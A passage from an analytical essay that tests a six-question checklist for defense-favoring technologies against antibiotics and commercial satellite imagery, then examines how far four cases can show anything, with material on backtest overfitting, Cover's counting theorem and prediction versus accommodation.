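For a while, new drugs arrived quickly enough to make up for these losses. Our World in Data's *Antibiotics and Antibiotic Resistance* places almost two-thirds of all antibiotic classes in a mid-century "golden age". By the 1970s new drugs were arriving more slowly, partly because companies found treatments for chronic disease more profitable. A patient may take a heart drug for decades but an antibiotic for a week, and doctors try to hold back the newest antibiotics to keep them effective. No one could have predicted from the 1945 file when the supply of new drugs would slow.

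### Deaths from resistance beside lives saved

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) provides the most comprehensive estimates of the harm from resistance, with 1.14 million deaths in 2021 attributable to it and 4.71 million associated with it. Attributable deaths are those that would have been avoided if the drugs could have treated the same infections, while associated deaths are those that would have been avoided if the patients had had no infection. If 40 of every 100 patients with a resistant infection die, and 30 would have died if the infection had been treatable, then 40 deaths are associated with resistance and 10 are attributable to it.

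Naghavi and colleagues multiplied several estimates, including how many people die of severe infection, which bacteria are responsible, how often those bacteria are resistant, and how much resistance raises the risk of death. They drew on 520 million records, but the records on deaths from severe infection covered only 23 of the 204 countries and territories. The uncertainty interval of 1.00 to 1.28 million looks narrow for a calculation that relies so heavily on modeling.

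IHME, a health statistics institute at the University of Washington, puts attributable deaths in 1990 at 1.06 million. The world's population grew by nearly half between the two dates, so attributable deaths per person fell by more than a quarter. Deaths among children under five more than halved, while deaths among people 70 and over rose by more than 80 percent. The study forecasts 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050, and the University of Oxford's *Antibiotic resistance has claimed at least one million lives each year* (2024) puts the total between now and then at more than 39 million.

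Resistance is still increasing. The World Health Organization found that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in its surveillance system was resistant in 2023, and that resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40 percent of the drug-bacterium combinations it tracked. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* cautions that 48 percent of countries did not report that year.

The popular figures for lives saved are much less reliable. The University of Adelaide's *Vignette 38* gives 80 million, Guinness World Records' *Most life-saving fungi* more than 200 million, and Popular Science's *In 1928, the discovery of ‘mold juice’* more than 500 million. None explains how its figure was estimated.

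A study of Italy by Marcella Alsan and colleagues provides much better evidence. Penicillin was scarce there until 1947, when it became free to anyone with a prescription. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Reductions in Mortality Rates and Health Disparities with the Introduction of Penicillin* (2019), deaths from diseases that penicillin treats, such as pneumonia and syphilis, then fell by 0.3 per 1,000 people, or 58 percent. Deaths from causes it doesn't treat, such as cancer, did not appear to change. The end of the war is an unlikely explanation, because the fall was slightly larger in regions less exposed to the fighting. In a country of about 46 million people, the fall amounts to about 14,000 deaths avoided each year.

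Penicillin deserves only part of the credit for what antibacterial drugs achieved, because synthetic sulfa drugs came into use in the 1930s. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* estimates that sulfa drugs cut American deaths from pneumonia by 17 to 32 percent between 1937 and 1943, and total mortality by 2 to 3 percent. Without penicillin, doctors would still have had sulfa drugs, at least until bacteria became resistant to them.

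Long-run trends also overstate the drugs' effect, because sanitation and living standards improved too. *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development* reports that probable bacterial infections caused about a third of deaths in the United States and Britain in 1901 and about 5 percent in 1990. Results for individual diseases are clearer. *The future of antibiotics* cites conservative estimates that the drugs save an extra 25 of every 100 patients with pneumonia caught outside a hospital, and 75 of every 100 with endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining.

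| Estimate | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 million deaths from resistance in 2021 (Naghavi and colleagues) | The same infections, but treatable | Models fill in for missing data |
| 4.71 million deaths associated with resistance in 2021 (Naghavi and colleagues) | No infection | Includes people who would have died of a treatable infection |
| 0.3 fewer deaths per 1,000 Italians (NBER) | Before and after 1947, against untreatable causes | One country, one drug |
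| 80 million to more than 500 million lives saved (popular sources) | None stated | No method |

In 2021, about 0.14 deaths per 1,000 people worldwide were attributable to resistance, roughly half as many per 1,000 as penicillin prevented in Italy. The two figures are more than seventy years apart, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

Subtracting the deaths from resistance from the lives saved would be a mistake, because the outcome label compares the world with antibiotics to a world without them, where doctors would have had no working drug for any of these infections. Most deaths from resistance are deaths that antibiotics no longer prevent. They would have happened anyway if nobody had discovered the drugs, since a resistant staphylococcus is mostly as dangerous as every staphylococcus was in 1930. The tractor alarm, by contrast, left its owners worse off than if they had never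 bought it.

Antibiotics can disturb the gut and allow dangerous bacteria to take over, and some patients die of infections after operations that surgeons would not have attempted without the drugs. These harms are small compared with the benefits, so a tester would label antibiotics "helped defenders" against natural disease whether they counted five, 25 or 75 years.

The remaining benefit is also large. Naghavi and colleagues estimated that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, more than twice the number they expect resistance to cause. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, one major resistant group, would prevent about 11 million.

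### Armies and weapons programs

The same banquet speaker said penicillin was "unable to serve anything but peaceful purposes", but its first large-scale military use suggests otherwise. The Allies stockpiled it for an invasion, and an army that can cure infected wounds can return more soldiers to the fight. The drug helps whichever army has it, much as in Nielsen's example of an army that vaccinates its own side.

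It is hard to say how much penicillin helped. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* reports that 15 percent of wounded soldiers died of infections in the First World War and 3 percent in the Second, and attributes the whole decline to the mass production of penicillin. But military doctors in the Second World War also had sulfa drugs and better blood transfusion, and penicillin was plentiful only in the last years of the war.

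Antibiotics also defend against some biological weapons, because a disease is less useful as a weapon when a drug can treat it. Fleming's test bacteria included the one that causes anthrax, which several governments studied as a weapon during the war. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American offices in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five, health officials offered preventive antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have been exposed.

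A hostile state may respond to antibiotics by looking for agents they can't treat. Former Soviet scientists have said that their country's secret weapons program worked on resistant bacteria. Much of the evidence comes from their accounts, and most of the program's records remain closed, so outsiders can't tell how far the work went. If it succeeded, it would have made such weapons as dangerous as they were before antibiotics, and defenders who relied on the drugs might have prepared less well in other ways.

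For deliberate attack, the label is "contested". Such attacks have been rare, the records are mostly secret, and whoever has the supply gets the military advantage. Question 4 gets "no verdict" in this setting because the 1945 file has no information on how an enemy might respond.

### Size and durability

The sheet gets the main verdict right, whether a tester counts all the answers equally or uses only question 4. But with the evidence of resistance included, antibiotics get four yeses, the same as seat belts and one fewer than public-key cryptography, judged for people and firms in 1976. That ranking makes little sense if the goal is to save lives.

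The sheet asks which side a technology helps, not how much or for how long. A funder who has to choose between two defensive projects needs both. One simple way to combine them is to suppose that a technology saves B lives in its first year and that the number falls by a fraction d each year. Over n years it saves

B × (1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

Suppose a new drug saves 100,000 lives in its first year but loses 10 percent of its remaining effect every year as resistance spreads, while a water filter saves 30,000 and loses 1 percent a year.

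| Period | Lives saved by the drug | Lives saved by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 651,000 | 287,000 |
| 40 years | 985,000 | 993,000 |
| No end date | 1 million | 3 million |

Both projects would get a yes on questions 1 and 2, and probably on question 4. The drug is better for about 40 years, after which the filter is better.

A tester in 1945 could have estimated B roughly, since death records showed how many people died of pneumonia and blood poisoning, and trials on wounded soldiers had shown that penicillin worked. The file also contains evidence that d was above zero, but nobody could have calculated it because it depended on how people would use the drug and how many replacements chemists would find. A tester could reasonably have recorded "large, and likely to wear off at an unknown rate", which would have been more useful to a funder than another yes.

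People can also change how quickly a drug loses its effectiveness. During the war, Fleming insisted that doctors in a trial at his hospital first test whether each patient's infection was sensitive to penicillin. Such testing reduces wasted treatment and slows resistance. Requiring a prescription does the same, but it adds a gatekeeper and so weakens the answer to question 3. In Vienna after the war, the danger came from a black market. The essay *The Third Man* describes the plot of the 1949 film of the same name, in which racketeers water down penicillin and so give patients the weak doses Fleming had warned against.

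If a seventh question about durability were added to the sheet, counting antibiotics as a success for the improved version would be overfitting, because the question comes from that case. A fairer test would use technologies whose durability played no part in writing the question, such as insecticides, which insects also come to resist, or vaccines, many of which have kept working for decades.

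## Commercial satellite imagery, judged in the 1990s

Commercial satellite images are pictures of the Earth from space that anyone can buy. A government can use them to spot an army gathering on its border, and that army can use them to choose which bridges to bomb. Whether they protect anyone depends on who buys them, how quickly the buyers act, and what the other side can already see.

In March 1994, the US government announced the terms on which American companies could sell detailed images, and it approved several satellites that summer. The assessment date is the end of 1994.

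### From secret satellites to open sale

American reconnaissance satellites began returning film from orbit in 1960, and both superpowers kept their best pictures secret. The public could buy images from the civilian satellite Landsat starting in 1972, but the early ones had a resolution of 80 meters, too coarse for most commercial uses. France's SPOT satellite offered 10-meter resolution in 1986, and the Soviet Union began selling images with 5-meter resolution in 1988.

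Resolution determines what a buyer can see. *Secrets for Sale* (Dehqanzada and Florini, 2000) lists the resolution needed to detect military targets: about 30 meters for a port, 6 meters for a bridge and 1.5 meters for a vehicle. Identifying the type of vehicle requires about 0.6 meters. A SPOT image could therefore show a harbor but not a tank, while a 1-meter image could show both.

After the Cold War, American companies that had built spy satellites wanted new customers. The CIA blocked their licenses because it feared that terrorists or hostile governments would buy the pictures, according to Reason's *Pix in Space* (1994). President Clinton opened the market with a directive, *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (White House, 1994). According to a memo asking him to sign it, the American lead was eroding as more countries built satellites, and the industry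 could be worth $5 billion to $15 billion by 2000.

The directive kept one important safeguard, now called shutter control. When national security or foreign policy was at stake, the secretary of commerce could order a company to limit what its satellites photographed or who received the images. The White House's public fact sheet, *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, described this power but left out a secret condition that any militarily useful satellite sold abroad must let the United States deny its data to an adversary. Because the condition was secret, it belongs in a file for the government but not in one for a foundation.

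### What people expected in 1994

The most useful forecast among these sources is in Brown's *International Peace Through the Free Market* (1994). Brown divides opinion into "techno-optimists" and "techno-pessimists" and sides with the optimists, who expected cheap, frequent images to make surprise attacks harder, treaties easier to verify and leaders better informed in a crisis. Brown thought an army might hide one tank but not a brigade of tanks.

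The pessimists expected rival countries to use the images to aim their weapons. They also worried that rich countries would buy more and better pictures than their poorer neighbors, and that a terrorist with a satellite navigation receiver could fly a light aircraft full of explosives into an important facility. A rater who remembers September 11, 2001 will probably overrate that last warning. The hijackers used airliners, and they didn't need satellite images to find such well-known buildings.

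Real wars also provided some evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *When Satellites Look Down on Us* reported that commercial images had shown missile sites and bombed refineries during the Iran–Iraq war. SPOT kept its customers' names secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether either army had bought them. Dehqanzada and Florini mention a report, which they could not corroborate, that Iraq bought SPOT images before invading Kuwait in 1990. The coalition that drove the Iraqis out did use commercial images. The Defense Department spent $5 million to $6 million on Landsat pictures alone, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*.

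*Secrets for Sale* came out in 2000, so it can't go in the 1994 file. It is still useful for scoring because it contains many definite predictions made just after the first detailed commercial images went on sale.

### Why speed matters

An invented example shows how the verdict depends on speed. A country needs six days to move its reserves to the border, and its neighbor needs ten days to gather an invasion force there. The country receives each satellite picture a day after it is taken. According to Brown, the shortest interval between passes over the same place was five days for SPOT in 1986 and two days for a planned satellite with 1-meter resolution.

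| | Pass every 5 days | Pass every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for a picture of the build-up | 6 days | 3 days |
| Time left before the invasion | 4 days | 7 days |
| Time the reserves need | 6 days | 6 days |
| Does the warning always come in time? | No | Yes |

The example assumes clear skies, a satellite pointed at the right place and someone who understands the picture at once. The last assumption is optimistic. Dehqanzada and Florini cite an estimate that government image analysts are wrong 90 percent of the time in their first three years. They also describe a picture *Newsweek* published in 1998 of what it said was an Indian nuclear test site, in which the supposed test hole was actually an animal pen.

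An attacker who wants to bomb a power station has no such deadline, because the station will still be there next month. Slow imagery is therefore more useful for attacking fixed targets than for watching an army. Fast imagery gives better warning, but it also lets an attacker find tanks and ships before they move.

The verdict also depends on what each side already has. If the neighbor owns spy satellites and the country has none, open sales give the country something new and the neighbor very little. If the country without satellites plans to invade, the same sales help it do so. The great powers had the least to gain because they already had better pictures, and they stood to lose their near-monopoly.

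### The six answers

The table separates three groups of defenders: states facing invasion, people who might be attacked by armed groups, and the public facing disasters and mass killings.

| Question | States facing invasion | Targets of armed groups | Public facing disasters and mass killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduces harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Directly? | No | No | No |
| 3. Without a central authority? | No | No | No |
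| 4. Wide availability favors defenders? | No verdict | No | Yes |
| 5. Defense gains as both sides invest? | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| 6. Misuse short of catastrophic? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three answers describe the technology's protective use in general. Brown said that images could reduce the hazard of surprise attack, and Landsat had helped firefighters locate 529 burning oil wells in Kuwait after the 1991 war. The answer to question 2 is no because a picture only helps if somebody interprets it correctly and acts on it. The answer to question 3 is no because the US government could stop the sale of images during a war, when a threatened country would need them most. Buyers could buy from France or Russia instead, but the 1994 decision was about American satellites.

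Question 4 has three different answers, depending on the use. For states facing invasion, optimists and pessimists both had plausible arguments, and nothing in the file allowed a comparison. An attacker might learn something from a picture of a power station, but its manager would learn little. Relief workers responding to floods and fires benefit from the pictures and have no opponent who could also buy them.

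On question 6, the pessimists thought imaging satellites could be as destabilizing as nuclear weapons. But the specific misuses Brown describes are sabotage and better-aimed attacks on military forces, neither of which meets the sheet's threshold.

### How the forecasts turned out

The commercial forecasts were too optimistic. Brown expected 1-meter commercial images by 1997, but the first commercial 1-meter satellite, Ikonos, didn't reach orbit until September 1999. EarlyBird 1, the first of the new high-resolution commercial satellites, launched in 1997 but stopped responding to commands soon after reaching orbit, according to *Sentinels Rising*. The Commerce Department had predicted that sales of unprocessed images alone would reach $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion a year by 1997. Vendors took in $150 million in 1999, according to *Discover*.

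Forecasts about security did better, although some of the predicted benefits didn't follow.

| Forecast | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties will be easier to verify | Brown | Partly held |
| Large surprise invasions will be harder | Brown | Mostly held |
| Likely detection will sometimes deter attackers | Dehqanzada and Florini | No clear case |
| Relief workers will respond better to emergencies | Dehqanzada and Florini | Held |
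| Terrorists could use the images | Brown's pessimists; Dehqanzada and Florini | Held, with a small effect |
| Attempts to control access will fail | Dehqanzada and Florini | Partly held |

**Treaty verification.** In 2002, after an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, an American research institute published commercial images of it. International nuclear inspectors now use such images routinely. But the United States and Russia relied mainly on their own satellites and on inspections to check each other's nuclear forces. In 2021, researchers used commercial images to find more than 100 missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert, but no treaty limited those silos, so this was not treaty verification.

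**Military build-ups.** Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers around the world printed commercial images of Russian troops and equipment near the border. The Middle East Forum's *The Glass Battlefield* describes them as the first public, verifiable evidence of the build-up. Governments usually keep their spy satellite images secret to avoid revealing what the satellites can do, but they can share commercial ones freely.

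The images didn't deter the invasion. Brown had written that images would not prevent every war but would force both sides to fight in the open, which was closer to what happened than the hope that detection would deter attackers. The Middle East Forum goes further and argues that strategic surprise is over for large conventional operations. Ukraine's August 2024 incursion into Russia's Kursk region is a reason for caution about that claim. It surprised Russia even though commercial and Russian military satellites were overhead, although it involved a much smaller force than Russia's invasion.

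In 2022, a charity used donations from Ukrainians to buy their military access to a Finnish company's radar satellite, which can see at night and through clouds. In January 2023, the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company that it accused of supplying radar images of Ukraine to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. Both sides in the war therefore appear to have gained, but the open market probably added more to Ukraine's abilities than to Russia's because Ukraine had no comparable satellites of its own.

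**Disasters and mass killings.** After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, volunteers used donated satellite images to map the damaged capital within days, and relief teams used the maps. Satellite images contradicted Russia's claim that the bodies found in the Ukrainian town of Bucha in 2022 had been placed there after its troops left. In October 2025, researchers at Yale used satellite images to document signs of mass killing in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Dehqanzada and Florini had hoped that publicizing such images might deter large-scale violence against minorities, but in Bucha and El Fasher the images provided evidence of the killings and did not prevent them.

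### RAND's study of public data

After September 11, US officials removed maps and other geographic data from government websites in case terrorists used them. *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study by the research organization RAND, examined how much difference such data made. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images for the US government, sponsored the study.

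The researchers first worked through possible attacks on American infrastructure, military sites and landmarks to see what information an attacker would need. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and identified 465 programs and offices that published geographic information. From these they chose the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information. They rated each one first on whether it was useful for choosing a target or planning an attack, and then on whether an attacker could easily get the same information elsewhere.

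| Finding | Share of the 629 datasets | Number of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Under 6 percent | At most 37 |
| Useful and hard to replace | Under 1 percent | At most 6 |
| Critical, meaning the attack could not happen without it | None | 0 |

The result is more reassuring because the researchers looked for the worst datasets. They explained that public data often helps people find a target but rarely includes the details needed to attack it, such as security routines or the layout of control rooms. Attackers can also visit in person or choose an easier target. The 2008 attack on Mumbai, which killed 166 people, fits this account. Investigators said the gunmen had studied Google Earth images, but an accomplice had also visited the targets repeatedly and filmed them.

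RAND's numbers cover federal data on fixed sites in an open country, not the sale of commercial images. An armed group trying to hit a warship or a base in a closed country can't simply scout the target on foot.

The second rating also makes each dataset look less harmful because the others exist. The researchers found more than 300 alternative sources outside the federal government, but noted that some took their information from federal ones. By this reasoning, every publisher could correctly say that its own data added little, even if the data together helped attackers a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask instead what decision they would want their whole field to make.

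### Restricting the pictures

Dehqanzada and Florini wrote that attempts to control access to detailed images were "bound to fail", because too many countries would own satellites for any one of them to cut off the supply. One American restriction was later relaxed for this reason. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign companies, and in 2020 regulators lowered the resolution limit from 2 meters to 0.4 meters because foreign companies were already selling sharper images.

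Washington has had more success with methods other than shutter control. During the 2001 war in Afghanistan, it bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the country. In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate, it suspended Ukraine's access for several days to a government program that supplied images from the American company Maxar. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs delayed and then withheld images of the region after a request from the US government.

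These restrictions mostly affect people who depend on American companies, including allies, journalists and relief groups. A ranking published by The Republic of Agora (2024) put Chinese commercial systems first in five of 11 performance categories and American ones first in four. In April 2025, the State Department accused a Chinese company of supplying images that helped the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, attack ships in the Red Sea. The company denied it.

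Dehqanzada and Florini were therefore right that one government would struggle to keep images from its enemies, but too confident that it could not cut anyone off. The "no" on question 3 held up well for buyers who relied on American suppliers. *Eyes Wide Open*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends keeping sales open while considering controls on images of particular locations to protect American and allied forces. Such controls could also leave civilians there without images they need.

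### The labels and the score

| Defender and harm | Outcome label | All answers equally | Question 4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| States without spy satellites facing invasion | Helped defenders | No prediction (a tie) | No prediction |
| People at fixed sites facing armed groups | Neither | Wrong | Wrong |
| Military forces and ships facing armed groups | Contested | Can't score | Can't score |
| Public facing disasters and mass killings | Helped defenders | Correct | Correct |

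The label for states depends heavily on evidence from Ukraine, where the benefit is hard to measure because allies would have shared some images anyway. States that already had spy satellites gained less, so "neither" is probably a better label for them. The label for fixed sites relies on RAND's finding that attackers had other ways to get what they needed. For military forces and ships, the main evidence is US government accusations, and outsiders can't tell how many attacks failed or succeeded because of commercial images.

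The sheet gave no prediction for the case that the 1994 debate was mostly about, but a tester could have recorded the conditions under which open sales would help the country under threat. In the example of the two neighbors, they help if pictures reach that country within four days of the first troop movements and its neighbor already has spy satellites. Brown's figures for satellite passes gave a rough idea of when the first condition might hold. The memo to Clinton listed countries that already had space industries, which was a starting point for judging the second.

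## How much a handful of cases can show

The six-question sheet's performance on the four technologies depends on which settings a tester counts. The table scores one setting per technology, using the setting where the sheet did best in the first column and the one where it did worst in the second. In both columns, every yes and no counts equally.

| Technology | Best setting | Result | Worst setting | Result |
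|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | People and firms facing eavesdropping | Correct | People and firms facing ransom demands | Wrong |
| Internet | Owners of connected computers, judged in 1974 | Correct | The same owners, judged in 1995 | Wrong |
| Antibiotics | Patients with bacterial infections | Correct | The same patients, the only setting with a clear label | Correct |
| Satellite imagery | Public facing disasters and mass killings | Correct | People at fixed sites facing armed groups | Wrong |
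| Total | | 4 of 4 | | 1 of 4 |

There are 12 ways to pick one scored prediction per technology, and only one gives four hits. Choosing that one favors the criteria, but four hits are also the strongest result that four cases can produce, so they are a good place to start.

### What four hits are worth

Someone who classified each technology by flipping a coin would get all four right 6.25 percent of the time. Researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. Four correct classifications out of four just miss that threshold, but five out of five would meet it, at 3.1 percent.

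Those figures apply only if the tester fixed the settings beforehand. Suppose instead the coin-flipper tosses once for every setting labeled "helped defenders" or "helped attackers" and reports the best result for each technology. There are three such settings for cryptography, two for the internet (one for each date), one for antibiotics and two for satellite imagery. The chance of at least one correct guess for every technology is 7/8 × 3/4 × 1/2 × 3/4, or about 25 percent.

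A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with a result. Under the exact method, the lower limit for four hits out of four is the accuracy p at which that result would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. Solving p⁴ = 0.025 gives about 0.40, so the interval runs from 40 percent, which is worse than a coin flip, to 100 percent. For the worst column, with one hit out of four, the interval runs from about 1 to 81 percent. A criterion that is right 60 percent of the time could easily have produced either column.

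A coin flip is also a weak baseline. If 75 percent of technologies help defenders, a rule that always answers "defensive" has a 32 percent chance of being right about all four of a randomly chosen set. In the best column, that rule would have been right about every technology except the internet. The sheet therefore beats it by only one verdict, the one from 1974, which depends on an answer to question 4 that rests mostly on a single page by Bob Metcalfe.

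Cases where the criterion and the lazy rule agree can't show which is better. The lazy rule calls every technology defensive, so even a perfect criterion would disagree with it only about technologies that helped attackers. The criterion would have to be right in five such disagreements in a row to get a result that coin flips would produce less than 5 percent of the time. If a quarter of technologies help attackers, finding five would take about 20 cases on average.

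### Trying many rules and keeping the best

Suppose 20 people each propose a useless rule, and the rules are independent of one another. The chance that a given rule misses at least one of the four technologies is 15/16, so the chance that all 20 do is (15/16)²⁰, or about 28 percent. That leaves about a 72 percent chance that at least one useless rule has a perfect record. If that record is published without mention of the other 19 rules, readers can't tell that it was luck.

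Investors know the problem of overfitting well because computers let them try thousands of trading rules on the same past prices. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues write in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (2016) that overfitting is now thought to be a primary reason why strategies that look good on paper often disappoint in practice.

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper by the same group, calculates how quickly the problem appears. A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return varies. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero. If a researcher tries ten worthless strategies on one year of data, the best of them should show a ratio of about 1.57. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent versions is almost guaranteed to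 find a worthless one that shows a ratio of 1.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) simulates the same effect using pure noise. As the number of strategies grew, the best one became almost certain to look statistically significant, but on fresh data it did no better than a strategy picked without any search.

A backtest of defensive criteria involves far fewer tries, but they add up quickly. The tester chooses how to word each question, which settings and dates to use, and how to combine the answers. Choosing which of the six questions to count gives 63 possible rules. If those rules were independent and no better than coin flips, the chance of at least one perfect record on four cases would be 98 percent. The rules share questions, so the real chance is lower, and a tester would need a simulation to estimate it.

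Readers can adjust for the number of tries only if they know it, and Bailey and colleagues complain that financial analysts rarely report it. A tester of criteria could log every wording and scoring rule, including the discarded ones, and raise the standard of evidence as the number of tries grows. One rule fixed in advance needs five straight hits to beat the 5 percent threshold, while the best of 20 independent rules needs nine.

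Statisticians have more refined corrections for rules that overlap. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes three of them:

- White's Reality Check, from 2000, tests whether the best strategy is really superior by taking account of every strategy the researcher examined.
- Hansen's version, from 2005, is better at detecting strategies that really work.
- Romano and Wolf's method, also from 2005, identifies all the strategies that beat the benchmark, rather than only the best.

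None of these corrects for another problem the same paper raises. Two pieces of backtesting software can give materially different results for the same strategy. The equivalent here is two raters answering the same questions differently.

Another common remedy is to reserve some cases, adjust the rule on the rest, and then check it on the reserved ones. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, consider this unreliable for investment strategies. One difficulty is that the researcher has often already seen the reserved data, as anyone testing a rule on the four famous technologies will have.

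The best protection against overfitting is to test on data that doesn't exist yet. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for presenting an investment strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on new data six months later. Someone proposing defensive criteria could make dated predictions about technologies that are new today, but it might take decades to learn whether the predictions were right.

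### How adjustable weights can fit almost any history

Since the sheet sets no weights, a tester could score a yes as +1, a no as −1 and "no verdict" as 0, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. A positive total would predict that the technology helps defenders, and a negative one that it helps attackers. But a tester who chooses the weights after seeing the outcome labels can make the rule fit those labels.

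A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how easy this is. Call each way of marking a set of technologies "defenders" or "attackers" a labeling. Six technologies have 2⁶, or 64, possible labelings. With N weights and p technologies, the number of labelings that some choice of weights will reproduce exactly is

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

"(p−1 choose k)" is the number of ways to pick k things from p−1, and it is zero when k is larger than p−1. For six weights and six technologies, the formula gives 2 × 32 = 64, which is every possible labeling. For six weights and eight technologies, it gives 240 of the 256 possible labelings.

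Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one item at a time. Suppose some weights reproduce a labeling of the first six technologies and give a seventh a total of exactly zero. A tiny change to those weights will push the seventh to either side without disturbing the other six, so that labeling extends in two ways. If no such weights exist, a labeling extends in only one way. With six weights, 62 of the 64 labelings extend in two ways, so 126 of the 128 labelings of seven technologies can be reproduced. Of those 126, 114 extend in two ways when an eighth is added, which gives 240.

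The theorem makes three assumptions. The weights can be any size, positive or negative. The dividing line between the two predictions stays at zero. If the tester can move it too, the count for eight technologies rises to 254. The technologies must also be in general position, which for six weights means that in any group of six or fewer, no technology's list of answers can be produced by adding and subtracting multiples of the others.

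Real answer lists often violate this last condition, so the formula gives an upper limit. Seat belts and public-key cryptography (judged for people and firms in 1996) have identical answers on the sheet, so any set of weights gives both the same prediction.

The four technologies in their best settings meet the condition, so a tester could find weights that produce any of the 16 labelings, including absurd ones. The last column of the table uses a weight of −2 on question 2, 2 on question 3, 1 on question 4 and zero on the rest.

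| Technology | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography, 1996 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Internet, 1974 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Antibiotics, 1945 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Satellite imagery, 1994 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

These weights classify the other three technologies correctly but wrongly predict that antibiotics would help bacteria. If antibiotics had helped bacteria, a tester could have presented the weights as a rule with a perfect record.

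Most people would reject these weights because they count a direct benefit against a technology. If every weight must be zero or positive, the totals for cryptography and antibiotics can't fall below zero, because neither has any negative answers, and only four of the 16 labelings remain possible. Fixing the weights before looking at any outcomes leaves only one possible labeling.

A perfect fit is also weak evidence about the next technology. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls a new item ambiguous if two sets of weights can both fit the old items but put the new one on opposite sides of the threshold. The table gives the results for six weights, assuming that every labeling they can reproduce is equally likely.

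| Technologies | Possible labelings | Labelings that six weights can reproduce | Chance that the next technology is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 (100%) | 100% |
| 6 | 64 | 64 (100%) | 97% |
| 8 | 256 | 240 (94%) | 83% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,048 (50%) | 55% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 33,328 (3%) | 30% |

After a perfect fit to eight technologies, a funder asking about a ninth would usually find that equally good sets of weights disagree about it. Cover notes that this calculation is for labels assigned at random. If protective technologies do tend to have similar answers, the fitted weights would generalize better than the table suggests. But a tester can't assume this, because it is the claim the backtest is meant to test.

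### Criteria whose authors knew the history

Everyone who has proposed a criterion for defensive technology knew about penicillin and the internet. A critic can say that the criteria were bound to fit these cases, so the fit doesn't count as evidence. Philosophers of science have argued about this problem, known as prediction versus accommodation, for nearly two centuries. A theory accommodates a fact if someone designed the theory to fit it, and predicts the fact if the theory fits without being designed to.

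Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, describes a widespread belief that evidence supports a theory less if it was already known when the theory was proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought a theory that predicted a surprising result could not have succeeded by luck. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought the timing was irrelevant, and that a theory proposed before the evidence was known usually seems stronger because its author had some other reason to believe it.

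The most extreme version of the critic's argument comes from the philosopher Ronald Giere, who held that facts used to build a hypothesis can't support it because they could not have refuted it. Colin Howson's counterexample uses an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, finds that 30 percent are black, and proposes that about 30 percent of all the tickets in the urn are black. The draws strongly support this hypothesis even though they were used to build it.

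Howson's example works because it estimates only one number from many draws. A backtest of four technologies with six adjustable weights has more numbers to estimate than cases. The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a similar distinction by asking how likely a hypothesis is to pass a test if it is false. A class's average exam score, calculated from the students' results, can't fit those results and be wrong. She contrasts this with a study of infants that compared many childhood experiences with many later traits. Some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so finding a few proved little.

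Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. One guard is the Akaike information criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability a model gives the data and subtracts one for each adjustable parameter.

Six weights that fit the four technologies perfectly score 0 − 6 = −6. The coin scores higher, at −2.8, because it has no adjustable numbers and gives the four labels a probability of 1/16. The weights would need to fit at least nine technologies perfectly to score higher than the coin. The formula is only reliable for larger samples, so this comparison is a rough guide, but it agrees with Cover's theorem that a perfect fit to four cases is very weak evidence if the weights are free.

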